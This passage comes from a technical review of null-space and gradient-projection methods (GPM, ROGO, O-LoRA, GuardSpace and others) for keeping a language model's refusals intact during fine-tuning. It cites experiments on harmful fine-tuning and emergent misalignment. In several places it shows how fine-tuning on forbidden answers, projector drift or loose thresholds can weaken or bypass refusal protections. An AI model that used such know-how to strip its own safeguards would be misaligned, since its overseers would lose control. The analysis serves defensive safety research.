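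SGP closed half the gap between GPM and joint training on CIFAR-100 and about a quarter of it on miniImageNet. It scored higher than GPM on tasks immediately after training on them, which is direct evidence that GPM's strict constraint had been limiting new learning. Loosening the constraint also caused slight forgetting, mostly of the earliest tasks.

Partial protection could do much more harm to a suppression. Suppose a forbidden prompt lies entirely along the direction with importance 0.825, and someone fine-tunes the layer on the forbidden answer at a learning rate of 0.1. Each step removes 1.75 per cent of the remaining error, so the layer comes within 1 per cent of the answer after about 260 steps. Without protection this takes 44 steps, and with exact projection the layer never learns the answer. Rare kinds of forbidden prompt would be the most exposed, because their directions have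 small singular values, so SGP gives them low importance. Even after 20 tasks, SGP fully blocked only about 37 per cent of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier of one network, and 18 per cent in another.

TRGP forgets little because it stores each task's scales separately and applies them only when the network performs that task. This works for image benchmarks in which the network is told which task each test image belongs to. A chatbot isn't told this, and if it applies scales learned in later fine-tuning to a forbidden prompt, the original weights no longer protect the refusal. TRGP also takes a lot of storage. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* that after 20 miniImageNet tasks, TRGP needed about 50 times as many parameters as the original network.

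Yang and colleagues' own method, ROGO, keeps the network at a fixed size. It identifies the main directions of the new task's gradients, then searches the protected subspace for directions within a chosen angle of them. Training may change the weights along the protected directions it finds, with a penalty on how far their scaling departs from the original. If it finds none, ROGO works exactly like GPM. The researchers report that ROGO is more accurate than several strong alternatives.

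ROGO reopens the directions that the new task needs most, which is sensible for continual learning. But if the new data contains forbidden answers, its gradients point along the directions that protect the suppression, and ROGO would reopen those first. The penalty would then only make relearning harder, as EWC's does, and enough training on forbidden answers could outweigh it.

### Separate adapters for each task

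Language models have wide layers, and many methods for them avoid storing a large set of old inputs. O-LoRA, introduced in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), trains a new LoRA adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) writes its constraint as

B<sub>i</sub>ᵀB<sub>t</sub> = 0 for every earlier task i,

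where B<sub>t</sub> is the B table of the new adapter. O-LoRA enforces this only approximately, by adding the squared size of B<sub>i</sub>ᵀB<sub>t</sub> to the loss as a penalty.

This uses few of a layer's directions. An adapter of rank 16 occupies 16, so a layer of width 4,096 could hold 256 mutually perpendicular adapters. In exchange, the protection is weaker than GPM's. In the LoRA update BA, the columns of B are directions in the layer's output, so the constraint makes adapters write to different output directions but does not stop a new adapter from responding to old inputs. If an old adapter turns a forbidden prompt into the output (1, 0), a new one can still add (0, 0.5), so the next layer receives (1, 0.5), which might be enough to change a refusal.

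In conference slides on *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak and colleagues note that O-LoRA can also limit a model's capacity to learn new tasks. Their alternative trains the full weight matrices.

### Constrained full fine-tuning

*Sculpting Subspaces*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, chooses protected directions from the weights instead of from old inputs. Before each task, it applies SVD to every weight matrix W and, like Subspace Tuning, protects the strongest directions. The method assumes that these hold the important knowledge. It reserves the weaker, low-energy directions for new learning by replacing the gradient ∇W with

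∇W − UUᵀ∇W VVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are the protected output and input directions.

Nayak and colleagues found that two ways of choosing what share of directions to protect worked best. One protects a larger share in layers that change the direction of their inputs less, with an average of 80 per cent under their settings. The other freezes a fraction (i − 1)/n of the directions during task i of a planned sequence of n tasks. This second rule freezes nothing during the first task, so it would be a poor choice for protecting an existing suppression. It also requires the developer to know the number of tasks in advance, because it would freeze every direction at task n + 1.

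They compared the method with O-LoRA on sequences of 5 and 15 language tasks using T5-Large, and on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark using Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average accuracy after the last task and backward transfer (BWT) in percentage points.

| Method | 5 tasks (%) | 15 tasks (%) | TRACE, 8 tasks (%) | TRACE BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 28.5 | 7.4 | 23.0 | −8.3 |
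| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 | 41.3 | 6.2 |
| Constrained full fine-tuning | 75.9 | 71.3 | 48.4 | 7.1 |
| All tasks trained together | 80.0 | 76.5 | 52.3 | |

The longer sequence includes different tasks, so even joint training scored lower on it. Each method's gap to joint training is therefore more informative than its raw score. Between 5 and 15 tasks, that gap grew from 4.2 to 6.9 points for O-LoRA and from 4.1 to 5.2 points for constrained full fine-tuning. This growth is consistent with a shortage of room for learning, but forgetting could also cause it.

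The positive BWT on TRACE means that accuracy on earlier tasks rose, on average, as the model learned later ones. But the model lost some of the skill it had before the sequence. Its score on school maths problems fell from 26.1 to 7.7, though its general knowledge held steady. In a comparison of responses to safety prompts, the final model did better than the original in 18 per cent of cases, tied in 78 and did worse in 4. This is weak evidence that the method protects refusals, because the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the original in only 2 per cent of cases.

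When Nayak and colleagues halved the settings that control the protected share, leaving more room for new tasks, average accuracy on five tasks with Llama-2 7B fell from 79.6 to 51.5 per cent. They say the method is sensitive to these settings and that fixing the protected share in advance can hinder learning over long sequences of tasks.

With 80 per cent of directions protected on each side of a square matrix, the formula blocks only 64 per cent of the independent ways to change the matrix. As Chavan and colleagues point out, it removes only changes that read from a protected input direction and write to a protected output direction. A protected input can therefore still produce a different output along the unprotected output directions.

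Their own method, Subspace Tuning, removes those changes too. When it protects 99 per cent of the input and output directions of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training can use only 41 of each. These allow 1,681 independent changes, about 0.01 per cent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Even so, five passes over science data raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions from 60.2 to 85.4 per cent, compared with 76.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. A large pretrained model can evidently learn some new tasks in very little space, perhaps because it already has most of the knowledge they require. The one exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on a different science data set, where 1 per cent was too little room and Chavan and colleagues had to free 10 per cent.

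They also tried repeating the SVD during training to regain room, since this opens some directions that were protected at the start. Repeating it every ten steps raised accuracy on medical questions from 72.4 to 76.6 per cent, but increased the drop in general benchmark scores from 2.1 to 9.8 points.

Methods like these never run out of space, because each new SVD marks a fixed share of directions as free. But this also means they cannot guarantee that any particular behaviour stays protected, and unlearned knowledge is most at risk. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that old inputs may have components along low-energy directions, and that training could reactivate directions whose small singular values kept them suppressed. Suppose unlearning reduced the singular value of a direction that carried hazardous knowledge from 3 to 0.01. SVD would rank that direction among the least important,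 and the method would use it for new learning.

### Blocking many behaviours at once

Theory suggests that a network can run short of room for learning even when no method explicitly freezes directions. Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, define a network's effective capacity by the lowest loss it can achieve across the tasks so far, so a higher value is worse. They prove that if each task differs from the last by at least a fixed amount, the accumulated deterioration grows without limit, whatever the architecture. The proof also assumes that the loss stays sensitive to each change in the data, which may not hold for tasks that overlap heavily.

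Their experiments included language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, code, scientific papers and books in turn. The loss tended to rise as new sources were added, even when 20 per cent of the training mix came from earlier ones, but it was lower in the larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments tested replay, not projection. The result is a reason to expect trouble over a long series of varied fine-tuning runs, but it doesn't show how many behaviours a projector could block.

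If a developer wants to block many behaviours from the start, how much their inputs overlap matters more than how many behaviours there are. Ten forbidden domains with similar prompts could take up less space than three that have little in common. Pooling all the examples under one energy threshold would leave more directions free for learning, but a domain with few examples could then lose its protection, as the unusual prompt did in the earlier 100-input example. Setting a separate threshold for each domain avoids this but fills the space faster.

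Another option is to protect only the directions that forbidden prompts don't share with ordinary text. In the illustrative layer, freeing the 100 common directions would raise the unprotected share of a harmless input's energy after ten domains from 10 to 70 per cent, and training would take only 1.4 times as long as with no protection. However, forbidden prompts also have energy in those directions, so ordinary fine-tuning could change the model's response to those prompts.

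## Why the protected directions shift during training

A developer computes a projector before fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning then changes the network on which the projector was based. For a method like OGD, which stores the gradients of old outputs, a Taylor expansion gives the size of the resulting error. Let f be an old output, w the weights at which the developer computed its gradient, and Δ the total weight change since then. To second order,

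f(w + Δ) ≈ f(w) + ∇f(w)·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

When the weights move from w by a small step Δ, a model output f changes by approximately ∇f(w)·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at w. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) uses projection to make the first term zero but leaves the second, which becomes 100 times as large when the weights move ten times as far in the same direction. OGD's protection is therefore a first-order approximation around the fixed weights w.

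Exact projection in every layer avoids this problem because each layer's output is linear in its own weights and its old inputs stay fixed. In practice, energy thresholds leave some directions unprotected and many methods cover only some layers, so errors in different layers can multiply.

For example, suppose a forbidden prompt gives a layer with weights (0, 0) the input (1, 0), so the output is 0. A projector blocks changes to the first weight, and fine-tuning on other data raises the second to 2. If training also changes an unprotected earlier layer so that the input becomes (1, 0.1), the output becomes 0.2. Either change alone would have left the output at 0. A LoRA adapter has the same structure within a single layer, because the output of its matrix A is the input to its matrix B.

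Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue from a similar calculation that constraining weights alone cannot preserve refusals. Leaving aside the layer's non-linear function, they approximate the change in its output as

W<sub>0</sub>Δh + ΔWh<sub>0</sub>,

where W<sub>0</sub> and h<sub>0</sub> are the original weights and input signal. A projector on this layer removes only the second term. The conclusion is right if earlier layers can change freely, but exact projection in all of them would make Δh zero as well. The approximation also drops the product ΔWΔh, which accounts for the whole change in the example above.

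### Networks that behave as if linear

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD does not forget its stored examples when the second-order terms vanish. Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, this is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. Earlier work had shown that the kernel stays constant during training in an infinitely wide network, which then behaves as if its output were linear in its weights:

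f(x) = f<sub>0</sub>(x) + ∇f<sub>0</sub>(x)·(w − w<sub>0</sub>).

The output can still be a complicated function of the input x, but the gradient for a stored example never changes. Every later update is at right angles to that gradient, so their sum is too. After any number of later tasks, the output for that example is exactly what it was when its task ended. With unlimited memory, this holds for every training example.

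The guarantee covers only the examples that OGD has stored. For other examples, Bennani and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average error, and this limit is lower for OGD than for ordinary gradient descent. It is little help with a suppression, because the average error can be low even when the suppressed behaviour returns on a few inputs, and those inputs matter most.

Real networks have finite width, so their kernels change during training. Bennani and colleagues found that widening a network's hidden layers reduced forgetting of the stored examples, as the theory predicts. They also built a variant, OGD+, that keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the current weights after each task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points. Each rotated-digits task rotates the digits by a further 5 degrees, and CUB200 is a collection of bird photographs.

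| Benchmark | Trainable weights per example in a task | Forgetting with OGD | Forgetting with OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits | 2 | 9.71 | 5.98 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.77 | 8.57 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.86 | 21.59 |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 12.99 | 12.89 |

Recomputing the gradients removed about 40 per cent of the forgetting on permuted digits and half on rotated digits, so stale gradients were a major cause there. Recomputing made no clear difference on the photographs. Bennani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of weights per example, which should keep the kernel more stable. But OGD still lost 13 to 21 points on the photographs, which a stable kernel cannot explain. Limited memory is a likely cause, since the stored gradients cover only part of each old task. Drift within a task may also contribute, because OGD+ recomputes gradients only between tasks.

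A language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned in full on 10,000 examples, has 700,000 weights per example. This makes nearly linear behaviour plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that drift can destroy a model's refusals even when fine-tuning at first seems unrelated to them. They divide alignment into skills, such as refusing harmful requests, and give each skill a set of ideal responses. Alignment loss is the fall in the average log-probability that the model assigns to those responses. For a small weight change Δ, this loss is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the skill's Fisher matrix at the original weights. The sensitive directions are those along which the loss rises fastest.

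They define an Alignment Instability Condition with three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a small number of directions account for nearly all of F, and alignment loss rises steeply along each of them.
- Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient g starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The strength of this effect is at least γ, where γ is greater than zero.

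The measure of coupling is the part of ∇g g that lies in the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of F. Here ∇g g is the rate at which the gradient changes as training moves the weights along it.

The gradient's turn acts like a sideways acceleration. An object that starts with no sideways speed and has a constant sideways acceleration γ moves γt²/2 sideways in time t. Springer and colleagues prove that early in training, movement in the sensitive directions, weighted in the same way, is at least this large, apart from smaller terms. Here t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. They conclude that alignment loss grows with t⁴, because it depends on the square of the distance moved. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, so a steady process could look like a sudden collapse.

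The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap because its lower bound on alignment loss omits an error term that may be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The law can still hold in particular cases, and a network with two weights can show how.

### What a projector does to the drift

Call the two weights x and y, and start both at 0. The protected behaviour is an output equal to x, which should stay at 0. The fine-tuning loss is

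L = a·y + c·x·y,

so its gradient is (cy, a + cx). At the start this is (0, a), which is at right angles to the protected direction. Ordinary gradient descent in very small steps moves y to about −at. The first entry of the gradient is then about −cat, which pushes x upwards, and x grows as

x ≈ c·a·t²/2.

With a = c = 1, x rises from 0.005 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2. If alignment loss is x²/2, it grows 16-fold over that interval, as the law predicts.

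Applying the projector diag(0, 1) at every step sets the first entry of each update to zero for any value of c, so x stays at exactly 0. The curvature still gives the gradient a component along x, but the projector removes it each time. Likewise, in any number of dimensions, if no update has a component in a fixed subspace, their sum has none either.

Springer and colleagues' proof assumes ordinary gradient descent with no projector, so it does not apply when a projector acts throughout training. It covers an undefended model, even if the developer checked at the start that the new gradient was orthogonal to the sensitive directions. Yet they argue that null-space defences (they cite the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, 2025) give only temporary protection, because curvature coupling inevitably steers training back into sensitive regions unless the projector is updated to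 track them. But the first example shows that coupling alone cannot defeat even a fixed projector.

A fixed projector can fail for a different reason. Suppose the protected output is

x + b·y²/2.

Its gradient at the start is (1, 0), so the projector is the same as before and still holds x at 0. But y moves to −at, which changes the output by b·a²t²/2, or 0.5 at t = 1 when a = b = 1. The squared error grows with t⁴ even though the projector has acted at every step.

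In this case the curvature is in the protected behaviour, not the fine-tuning loss. The drift occurs even when c = 0 and the coupling γ is therefore zero. Springer and colleagues suggest estimating γ before training to assess risk, but a developer could not use that estimate to predict whether a fixed projector will fail. An appendix to their paper lets the sensitive directions rotate, but it treats the rotation as a correction to training without a projector. The fourth-power law then holds only if the coupling is stronger than the correction.

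The two kinds of curvature can also cancel. Without a projector, the output in the second example changes by about (ca + ba²)t²/2. If b = −c/a, this is zero, so the behaviour barely changes early in training even though all three parts of the condition hold. For any other value of b, the squared error grows with t⁴, as the law describes.

### Evidence from language models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven data sets. Another model then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table shows five of the data sets.

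| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions from Alpaca | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

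Fine-tuning on just a hundred maths problems made the Qwen model much less safe. Not all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, though, since LoRA training on maths or dialogue summaries left the Llama model's score essentially unchanged.

To test for low-rank sensitivity, they estimated F from the gradients of 100 safe responses, each compressed to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. The sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions in every type of matrix they examined. Some concentration was inevitable because 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions, but the sensitivity also fell steeply across those directions.

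They then used F to calculate how far each model's total weight change lay in sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this overlap separated most of the damaging data sets from the benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because they damage safety. It did not clearly separate the data sets for LoRA. A large overlap at the end of training could also come from a gradient that pointed in sensitive directions from the start, without any effect of curvature.

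Springer and colleagues' experiments show that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and that larger weight changes in sensitive directions often accompany the damage. They did not measure γ, because the calculation required too much compute, and they did not test any projection defence, so their results do not show that a projector would have failed.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to the direction of misalignment. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf compared the first training step for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the direction that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary chat, but only 0.000003 for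 a random direction. The first two overlaps are small but thousands of times larger than chance, so some of the pressure towards misalignment exists before curvature has any effect. A projector that blocked the right direction could remove that part from the start.

Nadaf also tested a fixed projection of the weight gradient, which had no effect. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6 per cent of the time with the projection and 26.7 per cent without it. This result is not evidence of drift, because the projection may have blocked the wrong directions from the first step. Nadaf attributes the failure of later weight edits, which used the same kind of directions, to a similar problem: those directions overlapped with the ones that mattered in the weights only about as much as expected by chance.

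Direct measurements of rotation are scarce. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) started LoRA adapters in a subspace associated with alignment and measured how far they turned away from it during training. The adapters turned 41 to 54 degrees in three models, and 10 to 13 degrees with a penalty on such movement. The directions that matter for a fixed behaviour may turn by a different amount than the adapters do.

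### Recomputing the projector

If the protected directions turn, the obvious remedy is to recompute them. In the second example, the gradient of the protected output at any point is (1, by). A projector based on the current gradient restricts the weights to moving along (−by, 1), so x falls as y rises and their effects on the output nearly cancel. With b = 1, moving y from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.5 under a fixed projector. Computing the projector ten times at equal intervals reduces this change to 0.05, and computing it 100 times reduces it to 0.005.

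Recomputing the projector does not undo earlier drift, though. If the output has already drifted from 0 to 0.05, the new projector protects 0.05. Similarly, a developer who re-records a model's responses after its refusals have weakened may protect the weakened refusals.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested different refresh rates on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but for the reverse problem of preserving general abilities during safety training. The projector removes two directions from each update: the gradient of the loss on a small set of helpfulness examples and the gradient of the loss on a small set of truthfulness examples. The safety training used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Higher is better for every score in the table.

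| Projector | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Safety (StrongReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before safety training | 3.33 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| None | 1.57 | 63.22 | 63.60 |
| Fixed | 1.50 | 60.81 | 65.07 |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 65.04 |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| Refreshed every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 80.59 |

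Refreshing the projector every five steps preserved all of the model's factual accuracy, while keeping it fixed preserved none. But instruction following was worst with the most frequent refreshes, and general knowledge on MMLU was best with the fixed projector. Each refresh also uses a new batch of examples, so part of the benefit may come from sampling more data rather than from tracking drift. Two average gradients capture very little of a model's abilities, and a larger subspace built from layer inputs might become outdated more slowly.

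Refreshing the projector takes time. In Sun and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning runs, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with a refresh every 30 steps, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training. Replay, which mixed in 10,000 general examples, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, update the protected directions less often. They fine-tune 7-billion-parameter models on medicine, law and programming in turn, and recompute the directions that matter for safety after each subject. They combine the new directions with the old and keep only the strongest, which limits the size of the protected subspace but can discard old directions. On two GPUs, finding the directions took about 12 minutes per subject, and projection made each training step 18 per cent slower.

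This schedule does not correct drift while the model is learning a subject. Guo and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the model's answers to safety prompts. After each subject, they test the model on 200 harmful requests, and if its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent of its original value, they briefly retrain it on safety examples. They had to retrain it three times in 15 subject-training runs, so the projector and the penalty together did not always prevent the decline.

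CWAC, the method from Peng, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the projector fixed and adds a penalty for drift. At each training step, it runs an extra batch of harmful prompts through the current model and penalises changes in selected internal features from their original values. To find these features, a developer must first train a sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens. This is a separate network that rewrites the model's internal signals as a long list of mostly zero values.

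### Seeking flatter solutions

Another approach is to make drift less damaging. A given change in the trained weights does less harm if the loss around them is flat than if it rises steeply. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2021) combine this idea with GPM in a method called FS-DGPM, which they present in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning*.

Before each update, FS-DGPM temporarily moves the weights within the protected subspace in a direction that raises the new task's loss. It then computes the gradient at this worse point, using both new data and stored old examples, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. FS-DGPM also gives each protected direction an importance between 0 and 1, like SGP's, and raises or lowers it during training. After each task, it recomputes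 the whole subspace from its stored examples.

| Benchmark | GPM accuracy (%) | GPM BWT | FS-DGPM accuracy (%) | FS-DGPM BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits, 20 tasks | 74.54 | −7.17 | 76.96 | −7.45 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.18 | −1.17 | 74.33 | −2.71 |
| CIFAR-100 by superclass, 20 tasks | 57.33 | −0.37 | 58.81 | −2.97 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | 67.39 | 1.45 | 70.41 | −2.11 |

FS-DGPM was more accurate than GPM on every benchmark but also forgot more. The adjustable importances are not the only reason, since a version trained for flatness without them still had a BWT of −2.79 on the superclass benchmark. Rebuilding the subspace from a small store of examples may have lost some old directions. FS-DGPM also takes longer to train, because by default it needs two extra gradient calculations to find each temporary move.

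The rule for adjusting importance is a particular problem for suppressions. In FS-DGPM, Deng and colleagues loosen the protection on a direction when the new task's gradient along it has the same sign as the combined gradient of the new and old data. But the combined gradient includes the new one, so a strong new gradient can determine its sign even when the old data's gradient points the other way. If the new data's gradient along a direction is 2 and the stored refusals' gradient is −1, the average is 0.5, which is also positive, so FS-DGPM loosens the protection. This is more likely when the model has learned a refusal well, because the refusal's gradient is then near zero. Fine-tuning on forbidden answers could therefore loosen the protection on a refusal before the stored examples' opposing gradient grows large enough to restore it.

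## Null-space constraints that guard refusals during fine-tuning

GuardSpace, which builds a null-space projector into a LoRA adapter, has the best results so far of any projection method for preserving refusals. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* introduced it at ICLR 2026. GuardSpace suits a company that fine-tunes a model on data it did not write, such as a customer's, and wants the model to refuse harmful requests as reliably as before. The company runs the training itself, so it can apply any constraint.

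### How GuardSpace works

GuardSpace first feeds several hundred harmful prompts to the original model. At each linear layer it records the incoming signals for every token as the columns of a table X, then computes the covariance matrix

C = XXᵀ.

This matrix splits into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue equal to the energy of the recorded signals along it. An eigenvalue of zero means that none of the harmful prompts used that direction. If the columns of Q̂ are these unused directions, the projector is

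P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ.

Adam-NSCL chooses its free directions in much the same way, but it applies the projector to each training step. GuardSpace makes the projector part of the model. Ordinary LoRA adds BA to the frozen weights W, whereas a GuardSpace layer computes

(W′ + BAP)x, where W′ = W − B<sub>0</sub>A<sub>0</sub>P.

B<sub>0</sub> and A<sub>0</sub> are the adapter's starting values, and subtracting them leaves the model's behaviour unchanged at the start of training. Only B and A change during training. For a recorded input x, Px is zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output, whatever B and A are.

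This design avoids the optimiser errors described earlier, since Adam's rescaling and weight decay act only on B and A. The guarantee covers only the tokens in X, which come from the prompts, so it preserves only the model's choice of the first word of its reply to a recorded prompt. Each later word of a refusal also depends on the reply's earlier words, which the proof does not cover.

GuardSpace also changes the adapter's starting point. LoRA normally starts with B at zero. GuardSpace instead applies SVD to the product WC, which ranks the components of the weight matrix by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts. It uses the 128 weakest components as the starting adapter and freezes the rest.

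### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples at a time. Most examples came from an ordinary task, and the rest were harmful requests with harmful answers. A classifier then judged the model's answers to malicious prompts that were not in the training data. The table gives harmful scores after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Safe LoRA and AsFT are rival defences described below.

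| Harmful share of training data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 40.8 | 22.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 56.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 34.0 | 33.2 | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 40.8 | 20.8 | 2.4 |

When 200 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, GuardSpace kept the harmful score at 2.4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for plain LoRA. Both methods learned the maths about equally well, with GuardSpace scoring 24.4 per cent and LoRA 24.6, up from 13.0 for the original model. LoRA's harmful score fell from 56 to 34 per cent as the harmful share rose from 10 to 15 per cent, which suggests that results vary a lot from run to run, so GuardSpace's consistently low scores are stronger evidence than the size of any single gap.

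Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test of about 250 prompts. A score of 2.4 would mean six unsafe answers, and the original model's 4.4 would mean eleven, although an earlier preprint of *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reported 2.4 for the same model. The test is too small to show whether the fine-tuned model refuses more or less reliably than the original, and it could easily miss a weakness that affects one request in a thousand.

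An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows that the projector accounts for most of the method's effect. In these runs, 10 per cent of the data was harmful, and the task was either the maths problems or news classification.

| Version | Llama-2, maths | Llama-2, news | Mistral-7B, maths | Mistral-7B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.4 | 4.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| LoRA | 56.0 | 17.6 | 60.0 | 54.8 |
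| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| GuardSpace without the special starting point | 5.2 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

On Llama-2 with news data, GuardSpace without its projector was much less safe than LoRA. One possible reason is that its adapter had rank 128 and the LoRA baseline had rank 8, which gave it more capacity to learn the harmful examples. The difference in rank also makes comparisons of task accuracy less fair. With 10 per cent harmful data, GuardSpace scored 28.0 per cent in maths and LoRA scored 23.8, but this gap may be partly due to the larger adapter.

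The projector also worked on newer models. After the same maths training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful score rose from 9.6 to 74.0 with LoRA, but only to 12.0 with GuardSpace. Gemma-2-9B-IT's score rose from 2.0 to 50.0 with LoRA and to 2.8 with GuardSpace.

A further control replaced the projector with a random one. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals, was close to 100 per cent from the first epoch (one pass through the data). The paper presents this as proof that the particular directions in P matter. But with no projector, the rate stayed low for about six epochs. A true projector onto random directions should restrict training, so it is odd that the random matrix did so much more damage than no restriction. It may have enlarged the updates or differed in some other way, so the ablation is better evidence.

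### How a null space survives thousands of tokens

The proof requires directions whose eigenvalues are exactly zero, but there may be none. Most layers in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 inputs. If the harmful prompts average 20 tokens, the default set of 520 prompts gives each layer about 10,400 input vectors, more than enough to span all 4,096 dimensions.

A layer with two inputs shows the difficulty. Suppose the harmful prompts produce the signals (3, 0) and (1, 0). The eigenvalues of C are 10 and 0, so P is diag(0, 1) and the second direction is free. Adding a third signal, (1, 0.1), changes the eigenvalues to about 11 and 0.009. Neither is zero, so the strict rule makes P zero and the adapter can learn nothing. A developer who wants to train the layer has to treat 0.009 as zero. The third signal then has a component of about 0.09 in the free direction, so training can change the layer's output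 for that signal.

GuardSpace models learned their tasks, so the experiments must have left some directions free. A diagram in the paper describes the discarded eigenvalues as approximately zero, but the paper gives no numerical cutoff. The starting adapter adds to the uncertainty because computing it requires the inverse of C, which exists only if no eigenvalue is zero. When C has no inverse, GuardSpace adds small values to its diagonal, but the altered matrix then has no eigenvalues of exactly zero from which to build the projector.

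A high cutoff leaves more room for learning but weakens the protection by letting more of each harmful prompt through, as a low energy threshold does in GPM. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess both the cutoff and which prompts to use. The paper says the projector's default prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, but its citation and download link lead to SORRY-Bench, a different collection made up of requests that a model should refuse.

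Tests with different numbers of prompts suggest that an approximate null space can protect refusals better than an exact one. The tests again used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on school maths with 10 per cent harmful data.

| Prompts used to build the projector | Harmful score | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
| 220 | 4.4 | 26.8 |
| 320 | 5.2 | 27.0 |
| 420 | 4.0 | 27.0 |
| 520 | 3.6 | 28.0 |

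At 20 tokens each, 120 prompts supply 2,400 signals, which leave at least 1,696 of the 4,096 directions unused. The projector could protect all 120 prompts exactly, yet the model answered about a quarter of the unseen malicious prompts unsafely. With 220 prompts there would be about 4,400 signals, and an exact null space might no longer exist. But protection was far better, presumably because the larger sample covered more of the directions that other harmful prompts use. Covering enough kinds of prompt seems to matter more than keeping the output for each one exactly constant.

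The paper also measures how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal signals on 180 unseen harmful prompts. The average distance from the original model was 1.74 with GuardSpace and 9.71 with LoRA. The projector prevented most but not all of the movement, as expected if unseen prompts lie partly outside the protected subspace.

### Unseen kinds of harm

GuardSpace is useful only if it also protects refusals of requests unlike those in its sample. To test this, its developers built a projector from 520 hateful prompts about gender, race, nationality and religion, then tested the fine-tuned model on 340 hateful prompts about disability. The harmful score was 0.59 per cent, the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 34.41 per cent for LoRA. This is encouraging, but both sets come from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements about different groups, and are much more like each other than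 like requests for malware or weapons instructions.

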